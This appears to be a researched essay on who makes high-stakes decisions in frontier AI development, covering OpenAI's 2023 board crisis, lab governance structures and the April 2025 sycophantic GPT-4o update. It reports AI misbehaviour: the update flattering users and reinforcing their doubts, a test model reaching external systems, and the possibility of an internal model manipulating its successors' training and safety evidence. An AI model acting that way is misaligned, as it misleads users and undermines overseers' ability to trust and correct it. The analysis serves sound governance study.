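# High-stakes decisions in AI development: who makes them and whether the stakes are recognised

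## What a high-stakes decision is, who can take it, and what recognising the stakes means

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. These companies decide how much computing power to buy, how to train each model, whether staff may use it, whether the public may use it, and on what terms. Most of these choices are ordinary business, but some are high-stakes decisions, meaning that at least one option carries a serious risk of large or hard-to-reverse harm to many people.

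Few people take part in high-stakes decisions about AI. Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that "a handful of executives and officials" settle such matters in private meetings, without political accountability, while financial and political incentives push them to go faster. The piece is opinion, and its charge of unaccountability fits executives better than officials, since a president, unlike a chief executive, answers to voters. But an outsider who wants to know how a decision was made does have to start with very few people and ask which of them could have chosen differently.

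### From the first cheque to published weights

A decision point is a moment when someone can still choose differently and the choice shapes much of what follows. A frontier model passes through about seven.

| Decision point | Who usually decides | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding the training run | Chief executive and board, with investors' money | Partly: the company can cancel or resell computing capacity, at a loss |
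| Training | Engineers and researchers on method; research leads and the chief executive on whether to go on | Largely: staff can stop a run and delete the model, but they keep what they learned |
| Internal deployment (use inside the company) | Research leads, chief executive | Partly: switching the model off is quick, tracing everything it changed is not |
| Testing | Safety staff run the tests; a safety committee advises on the results | Largely, while the model stays inside |
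| Release | Chief executive for a major model, often a product lead for an update | Partly: the company can withdraw the model but not the uses people have already made of it |
| Access terms | Product and policy leads; a minister or president where the state is customer or regulator | It varies: a contract can change next month, exported hardware rarely comes back |
| Publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Chief executive, sometimes the board | No, once others hold copies |

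In practice the order is looser than this. Testing runs throughout, and staff may start using a model before the last results are in. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes only three stages. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and watches their behaviour closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse at scale once the public has them.

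Funding harms nobody directly, but it narrows later choices, because a company that has paid for a year of computing capacity has a strong reason to use it.

Companies increasingly treat training as more than a technical matter. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's main set of safety rules, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety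 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests, which shows that a model can affect the outside world before anyone decides to release it.

Internal deployment gets less public attention than release, and arguably deserves more now that AI companies have begun to hand their own research to AI models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a model heavily used inside an AI company might have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. Turning off that model would not repair any successors it had manipulated. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of this sort than any model it has already analysed publicly, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. It then reviews the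 decision to deploy in the next of the risk reports due every three to six months. Outsiders therefore learn of the decision after the company has made it.

Whoever signs off on a model's test results has to judge how much doubt to accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities only as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

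When a company decides whether to release a model, much depends on whether it treats the decision as routine. OpenAI released, as a routine update, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users in April 2025, while Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Governments also help decide who may use a model and for what. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in early 2026 over who sets the limits on military use, and in June the US government forced Anthropic's newest models offline. Governments also control access to the hardware that AI runs on. The US, for example, reopened the sale of advanced AI chips to China in 2025 and 2026.

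### Where ordinary choices end

William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, whose job was to make AI systems do what people intend, and then resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he calls a decision "high risk" if someone can reasonably argue that at least one option carries some chance of disaster or something worse, such as human extinction. The danger does not have to be demonstrated. His example is the Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, which some of the project's scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations before the test indicated that this would not happen. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence but would have opposed it if the evidence had been weaker. He thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

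He draws up eight principles for people in that position. Two apply to high-risk decisions in general. Decision-makers should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, involving at least some people who have no money or power at stake, and should impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Four more are for developers who justify a risk by the need to beat a rival. They should have an exit strategy, keep checking how close the race really is, ask how bad it would be if the rival won, and seriously try the alternatives to racing. The last two are to give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account, and to notice when one can no longer follow the other principles.

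Saunders ranks kinds of evidence by how close they come to being overwhelming. Mathematical proof comes first, though nobody knows how to state the risks of AI mathematically. A safety case, a structured argument that a system cannot behave dangerously, ranks some way below proof if scientists broadly accept it and tests back it up. Extensive tests that try and fail to bring out dangerous abilities come next. Patching, where developers see a model do something dangerous and block that behaviour without understanding its cause, ranks much lower, and "vibes" come last. Saunders considers patching unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, because there may be any number of similar problems.

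Saunders also suggested that benefits should exceed harms by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one. Readers objected. One imagined an American project with an 8 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover and a more reckless Chinese project with a 50 per cent chance. Because 50 is only about six times 8, the tenfold rule would stop the American project and leave the more dangerous one to go ahead. Saunders dropped the ratio and would now ask for something like a 95 per cent chance that the action does net good, allowing for the decider's own bias. He deliberately keeps the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, because he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction. But the objection still bears on what counts as a high-stakes decision. Waiting can be dangerous too, so a decision to hold back may be as high-stakes as a decision to go ahead.

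Another reader doubted the call for broad authority, arguing that organisations under public pressure tend to produce public relations instead of the truth. Saunders conceded that this principle was under-defined, but he still wants companies to try to answer to a wider group of people, even if cautiously.

His definition is based on the chance of disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, emphasise permanence and speed instead. They expect AI to raise "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession", and they call the developments behind these decisions forks in the road of human progress. For example, rules on the rights of digital beings, or on who may claim resources in space, could fix the course of events for a very long time without killing anybody.

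MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for "rapid succession" on how fast AI and human research effort are growing. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI "researchers" the world can run grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They argue that if these trends last until AI contributes as much research as people do, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

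People would not speed up to match. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part, wrote afterwards that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The forecast may well be too high, since 25-fold growth in research labour need not bring anything like 25-fold growth in results. But even a much smaller speed-up in the technology would give people less time for each decision if they deliberated no faster than before.

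Only the word "large" is still vague. The severe harms in OpenAI's legal framework include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That threshold is usable for an engineered outbreak or an attack on a power grid, but a harm that affects hundreds of millions of users slightly might never reach it, and neither might a shift in the balance of power between states.

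### Who decides on paper and who decides in fact

Formal authority is the power to decide that a charter, contract or law gives to a person or body. Effective authority is the power to settle the matter in practice, whoever has formal authority. At Anthropic, even working out who has formal authority takes a lot of work. Chris Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) describes a trust that appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The trust is designed to have five members, none with a financial interest in the company. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and so control the other three seats. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

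Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy that follow from it. The board and the trust are informed promptly afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

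At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Since October 2025, an agreement with California's attorney general has given the board committee explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

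Formal power to make a decision may not hold under pressure. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days.

People well below the boardroom can also have effective authority. An engineer who picks the signal that a model learns from may make a decision that nobody senior knew was needed. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level, and that a senior executive asked whether one couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made it. Their influence was informal and did not last. By Saunders's account, many or all of those who spoke up have since left.

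Saunders distrusted the leadership when he left, and his account gives only one side. Much of the evidence on effective authority is similarly one-sided. Companies publish their rules but rarely their arguments, and Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed."

### Three ways to miss what is at stake

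A person with full authority to decide can still misread the situation. In the standard account, published in 1995 by Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on pilots, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The model grew out of research on accidents. Researchers had attributed a large share of fatal crashes to bad decisions, but many of these errors occurred earlier, while the pilot was still working out what was happening. The decision itself was often reasonable given the pilot's mistaken understanding.

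Suppose a chief executive has to decide whether to release a model that in tests gave real help with making a biological weapon.

- At the level of perception, the testers' finding drops out of the two-page summary, and the chief executive never sees it.
- At the level of understanding, the chief executive sees that the model scored 40 per cent on an exam in laboratory problem-solving and takes this for a poor mark. Trained virologists score half that.
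- At the level of projection, the chief executive knows that the model outdoes specialists but trusts the filters that block dangerous questions, and does not foresee that users will find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, within weeks.

The model goes out in all three cases. More data would have helped only in the first.

Recognising the stakes is mostly a matter of understanding the situation and projecting what could follow from it. Someone can have all the facts and still see the decision as a product launch or a trade concession. Recognising the stakes is also different from being cautious. In an interview that Austin quotes, Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. One can disagree with that position, but he does recognise that bad things may happen.

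"Situational awareness" has two other uses in AI, both unrelated to Endsley's. Researchers apply it to models that can detect when someone is testing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it as the title of a widely read 2024 essay on the coming of superintelligence.

### Judging the decision apart from its result

Five questions keep these matters apart in any particular case.

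1. Who had formal authority? Charters, contracts and statutes usually give the answer.
2. Who had effective authority? A rough test is whose refusal would have changed the result.
3. What did the deciders know at the time, and what could they have learned by asking?
4. How did they classify the decision? A company that calls something a routine update will send it to different people from one that calls it a safety question.
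5. What followed?

The outcome is often the easiest of these to establish, but knowing it tends to distort our answers to the other questions. A company that releases a model with a one in twenty chance of disaster will look prudent nineteen times out of twenty, though a disaster becomes more likely if it keeps taking that risk. A careful release can still go wrong because of a flaw that no test available at the time would have found. We can't tell from either result whether the people who decided had good reasons.

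Knowing how events turned out biases people's judgement of them. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff showed that readers who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more foreseeable than readers who don't, an effect now called hindsight bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge medical decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a heart patient despite a known risk of death. Participants rated the same choice, made on the same information, as worse when the patient died.

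Companies can build the same mistake into their review procedures. When Anthropic reviews a decision to deploy a model internally, it undertakes to discuss whether the decision appears reasonable in light of noteworthy information that has come out since. That is a sensible way to decide what to do next, but an unfair way to judge the people who made the decision, because they did not have the new information and because a lucky result can make a weak argument look sound. What they wrote down beforehand is better evidence. OpenAI says that when it accepts a risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. An outsider with access to such a record could compare what the company expected with what it had reason to expect, without knowing the outcome.

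## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and takes him back, November 2023

Companies rarely let outsiders see what their directors knew when they made a decision. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is an exception because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, later sued the company for betraying its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. By the time it ended, most of the people behind Altman's removal had testified, and lawyers had shown the court many of their text messages. The jury, which had only an advisory role, sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

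### The board's power on paper

In 2023 a charity controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary it had created in 2019 to raise capital. The charity's board could hire and fire the chief executive, and its independent directors held no equity. OpenAI's charter states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so the directors did not answer to shareholders (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no vote.

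The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

With Sutskever, the outside directors had four of the board's six votes. In testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed her removal from the board with Altman and at one point supported it, but weeks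 later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

### Five days

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the change on Friday, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. It gave no example. Brockman, who was to lose his position as chair of the board but keep his job, resigned.

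Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to keep OpenAI running without Altman. They held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would run OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and found the other directors "a lot more supportive", but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers by Saturday for a new company to take in OpenAI's staff.

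On Sunday the board declared that it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Fortune (2023) reported that late that night Microsoft announced Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. Meanwhile, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. Altman asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and Murati answered "Directionally very bad." At one point he offered to walk away if that would help.

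In a letter on Monday, OpenAI staff threatened to resign and join Altman at Microsoft. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) puts the eventual number of signatories at more than 750, out of a staff of roughly 770. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman went without a board seat until the following March and the new board commissioned an outside investigation.

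### Why the legal power was not enough

The board still had the right to dismiss Altman, and the directors could have ignored the letter and continued to govern a company with perhaps twenty employees. But they needed staff, money and computers to use their authority, and other people controlled all three.

Employees had a financial interest in OpenAI that the independent directors did not share. At the time of the dismissal, a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Holding no equity protected the independent directors' judgement from concern for the share price, but it also let them risk the company's value without losing money themselves, while employees would bear the loss.

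Money was not everyone's motive. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity, and CTech quotes him as saying that without his reversal "the company would be destroyed". He is hardly a disinterested witness, since Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Campbell's reasoning would have applied to many colleagues, because once enough people seemed ready to leave, even someone who distrusted Altman had a reason to want him back.

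Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible by offering them somewhere to go together. It also had rights to OpenAI's technology and the data centres to run it. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella told New York magazine soon afterwards, as quoted by The American Bazaar, adding that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Musk's side called the episode a coup. Nadella testified that he had been talking about technology rather than control, and that nobody had warned him of the dismissal. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he thought the board's handling of it was "amateur city". The evidence is consistent with Microsoft being taken by surprise and then moving fast, and it could have had a large part in deciding how the crisis ended without having planned it.

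The witnesses disagreed about how much computing power OpenAI needed. Sutskever, asked in court whether powerful AI was possible without large amounts of capital, replied that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat", and that without funding "there is no big computer". Campbell accepted that commercial products needed such computing power but told the court that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If she is right, a much smaller OpenAI could still have served its charter, perhaps through research or policy work, though it could not have stayed among the companies building the most capable models.

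Murati may have been the one person whose refusal could have changed the outcome. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and the board had put her in charge. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimise its decision before she would serve, and did not understand that her support would do this. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both may be right. If Murati had told her colleagues on Friday what she had told the directors, fewer people might have signed the letter, but the board had voted without making sure that she would tell them.

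### What the directors knew, and what they thought was at stake

Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She told the court she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports the testimony of Shivon Zilis, a director at the time and a close associate of Musk. She said the entire board had voiced extreme concern at not hearing of the launch in advance. Toner concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

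The directors had experienced these things themselves. Much of the rest came from Murati through Sutskever. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared that if Altman heard of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

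In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him how he knew what he had written in the memo. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, and he had not checked it with that executive. He had also not asked Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's departure from an earlier employer, and said, "It didn't occur to me," when questioned about this.

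One of the unchecked claims directly concerned safety. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a company lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal review body, the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he testified. The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he did not recall discussing such interviews with the directors.

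The directors were even worse at predicting what would happen next. Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Secrecy also contributed, since the directors could hardly find out how the staff or Microsoft would react while hiding the plan from Altman.

The directors seem to have had a firmer view of the distant stakes than of the immediate ones. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and only did not want his "hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can). Her account is second-hand and was written during the dispute. But Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent.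 Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". So two of the four directors who had voted together disagreed about whether their decision was worth the company's destruction, a question they should have settled before the vote.

Altman saw the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" that took him entirely by surprise. He testified that the board gave him little justification beyond claiming he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). He rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Even Murati described her criticisms of him as "completely management related".

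The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the investigation. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

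OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened, though she was Musk's witness. Sutskever, who had more reason than most to complain, said he knew of no grounds to doubt the two men's independence.

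WilmerHale concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with Toner's testimony that Altman resisted oversight. No director seems to have thought that a particular model was about to hurt people, but they thought they could not rely on what Altman told them. A board in that position cannot oversee safety either, because nearly everything it knows about safety comes through the chief executive. The directors had a serious reason to act, but they had prepared only for a change of management, and the dismissal became a test of who controlled the company.

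### Who could stop a release now

OpenAI and its rivals have since settled the question of control in quite different ways.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Who could remove that person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive; separately, the nonprofit's safety committee | The company's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the nonprofit's board can replace the company's directors |
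| Anthropic | The chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of whose members a trust elects |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chair | In practice nobody, since he controls the election of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Its own chief executive, or Alphabet's | Alphabet's chief executive can remove DeepMind's, and Alphabet's board can remove Alphabet's |

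OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which in October 2025 became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation owns only 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but a special class of stock gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release.

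The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony and his statement that nobody pushed back. In 2023 the board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive. A delay threatens nobody's job and leaves the value of the staff's shares largely intact, so a committee can probably impose one without a staff revolt.

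The directors still depend on the company for information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff for overseeing the business, and the committee's members are part-time. The two boards also overlap almost completely. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign, argues in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that this greatly weakens the nonprofit's power to hire and fire directors, because its board members would mostly be firing themselves. OpenAI agreed that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit board. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed Kolter as the only such director.

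At least one new director has stated the stakes openly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of "a meaningful risk" that fast progress would very soon bring a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

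Anthropic also separates ownership from control of the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects enough directors to dismiss a chief executive. The trustees cannot stop a release themselves, so they would have to find directors willing to do it or replace those who were not. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes the rest of the arrangement, which Anthropic disclosed when it filed to go public. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. They can give away 80 per cent of their equity, as each has pledged to do, and keep that vote. They lose it if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

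This structure protects Anthropic from outside shareholders better than OpenAI's structure protected it from Microsoft in 2023. It does less to limit pressure from employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the flotation to put the structure under increasing pressure, and one reason may be that staff who can easily sell their shares will watch the price. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular founder, which the trust has never had to attempt, they would face much the same problem as Toner and her colleagues.

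At Meta, Zuckerberg holds both the formal and the effective authority. He owns nearly all of a class of shares with ten votes each, which has given him a majority of the votes since the company went public in 2012. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss him, but he could then vote them out. Investors can sell their shares and engineers can resign, but neither group can outvote him.

Google DeepMind is a division of a larger company, so its head can hold back a model only as long as Alphabet's chief executive agrees. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a legal structure that would give it more independence, and that Google had ended the talks. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have power over both executives because their special shares have long given them just over half of Alphabet's votes combined. They take little part in routine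 releases, but they could replace the board.

### One person or a committee

Some people who worry about AI see an advantage in control by one person. Zuckerberg presumably does not want to die in an AI catastrophe, and if he came to believe one was close, he could order a halt immediately. A committee might wait for better evidence while the company carried on.

Committees that decide by majority amplify whichever way their members already lean, which lends support to the worry about them. Suppose the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and each person who looks at it has a 40 per cent chance of voting to halt. A single controller then halts 40 per cent of the time, a five-member board about 32 per cent, and an eleven-member board, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's, about 25 per cent. This is the reverse side of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If clearer evidence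 raises each person's chance to 60 per cent, the boards halt more often than the individual, at about 68 and 75 per cent.

The opposing argument is that individuals vary more than committees, because a committee averages out its members' temperaments. If individuals control several companies, some companies will be very cautious and some very reckless. The cautious ones can't offset the reckless ones, because a cautious company can hold back only its own model, while a reckless one can release a dangerous model on its own and push its rivals to hurry. Suppose five companies would each accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Now suppose instead that four would accept 1 per cent and the fifth 6 per cent. The average is the same, but if competition pushes the four up to 3 per cent, every company is taking more risk than in the first case.

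Variance looks better to someone who expects disaster by default, because an eccentric owner might stop where committee-run companies would all carry on. But one company stopping would do little unless it was well ahead or could persuade the others to stop too.

It also matters what sort of person ends up in control. Sutskever testified that whoever is in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that it is very hard for a saint to get there. Critics of individual control add that Meta, Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done worse on safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Six companies are too few to show much, and Google DeepMind doesn't fit the argument well, since its parent company's two founders hold the deciding votes there. An owner's control may also outlast their judgement. Altman testified that when Musk wanted control of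 OpenAI, his co-founders asked what would happen to it when he died, and that Musk said maybe it should pass to his children.

The four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 acted unanimously and, if anything, too soon, so they were not an example of a committee too hesitant to act. The voting rule may matter more than the number of people. If each of five people could halt a release alone, and each had the same 40 per cent chance of doing so, it would be halted 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's present rules partly follow this approach, since the chief executive and the safety committee can each stop a release without the other. Such a rule would also block many safe releases. The 92 per cent figure assumes that the five people judge independently, which they cannot do if they all rely on the same source, as the directors who dismissed Altman relied heavily on Murati.

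## A routine ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

Removing Altman took a board vote, but seventeen months later OpenAI needed only an ordinary product decision to change how ChatGPT responded to about 500 million people a week. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised bad ideas and reinforced people's anger and doubts, and within three days OpenAI began to withdraw it. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means pleasing people at the expense of what is true or good for them.

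OpenAI published a short apology, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the update, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes with unusual frankness how the company made its decisions. Employees later gave their own account to New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who published it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

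### What went into the new version

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, engineers took a model already trained on a vast amount of text, trained it on examples of ideal answers and then applied reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer on things such as whether it was correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, and those weights shape the model's personality.

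For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so giving their ratings more weight made the model more agreeable.

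OpenAI had a commercial reason to like this kind of data. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that an internal shift towards user feedback had raised ChatGPT's daily use so much that someone who worked on the model called it a "'wow' bump".

### The decision to launch

Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to some users and comparing how the users responded. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

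The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model at length before a launch to see how it behaves. Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off.

The accounts differ on how clearly staff identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the channel dealt with GPT-4o in general, since OpenAI concedes that its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The reporters, though, present the channel as part of the team's objection to HH. If the employees' version is right, the decision-makers set aside a correct diagnosis, which is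 a good deal worse than having only a vague unease to interpret, as OpenAI's version implies.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters name the person who made the final decision, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any involvement by its Safety Advisory Group or board. Turley or Altman could presumably have blocked HH. The Model Behavior team objected, but the launch went ahead, so it evidently lacked that power. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality."

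OpenAI had tests that could block a launch, mostly for direct harm by a malicious user. It also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It tested for invented facts and deception too, mainly to track progress, but had no launch test for sycophancy. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it made no advance announcement and published release notes with little detail.

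OpenAI says it had to choose between good results from automated tests and A/B tests and the subjective impressions of a few testers, and it chose the test results. It has since called this the wrong decision, and the mistake was recognisable at the time. OpenAI describes the testers' "vibe check" as a way to catch problems that those tests might miss, so good test results were not a reason to dismiss the testers' concerns. Waiting would also have done little harm, since users already had a working model and would have lost only a few weeks of improvements while the testers worked out what bothered them.

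### Why the good results could not settle the matter

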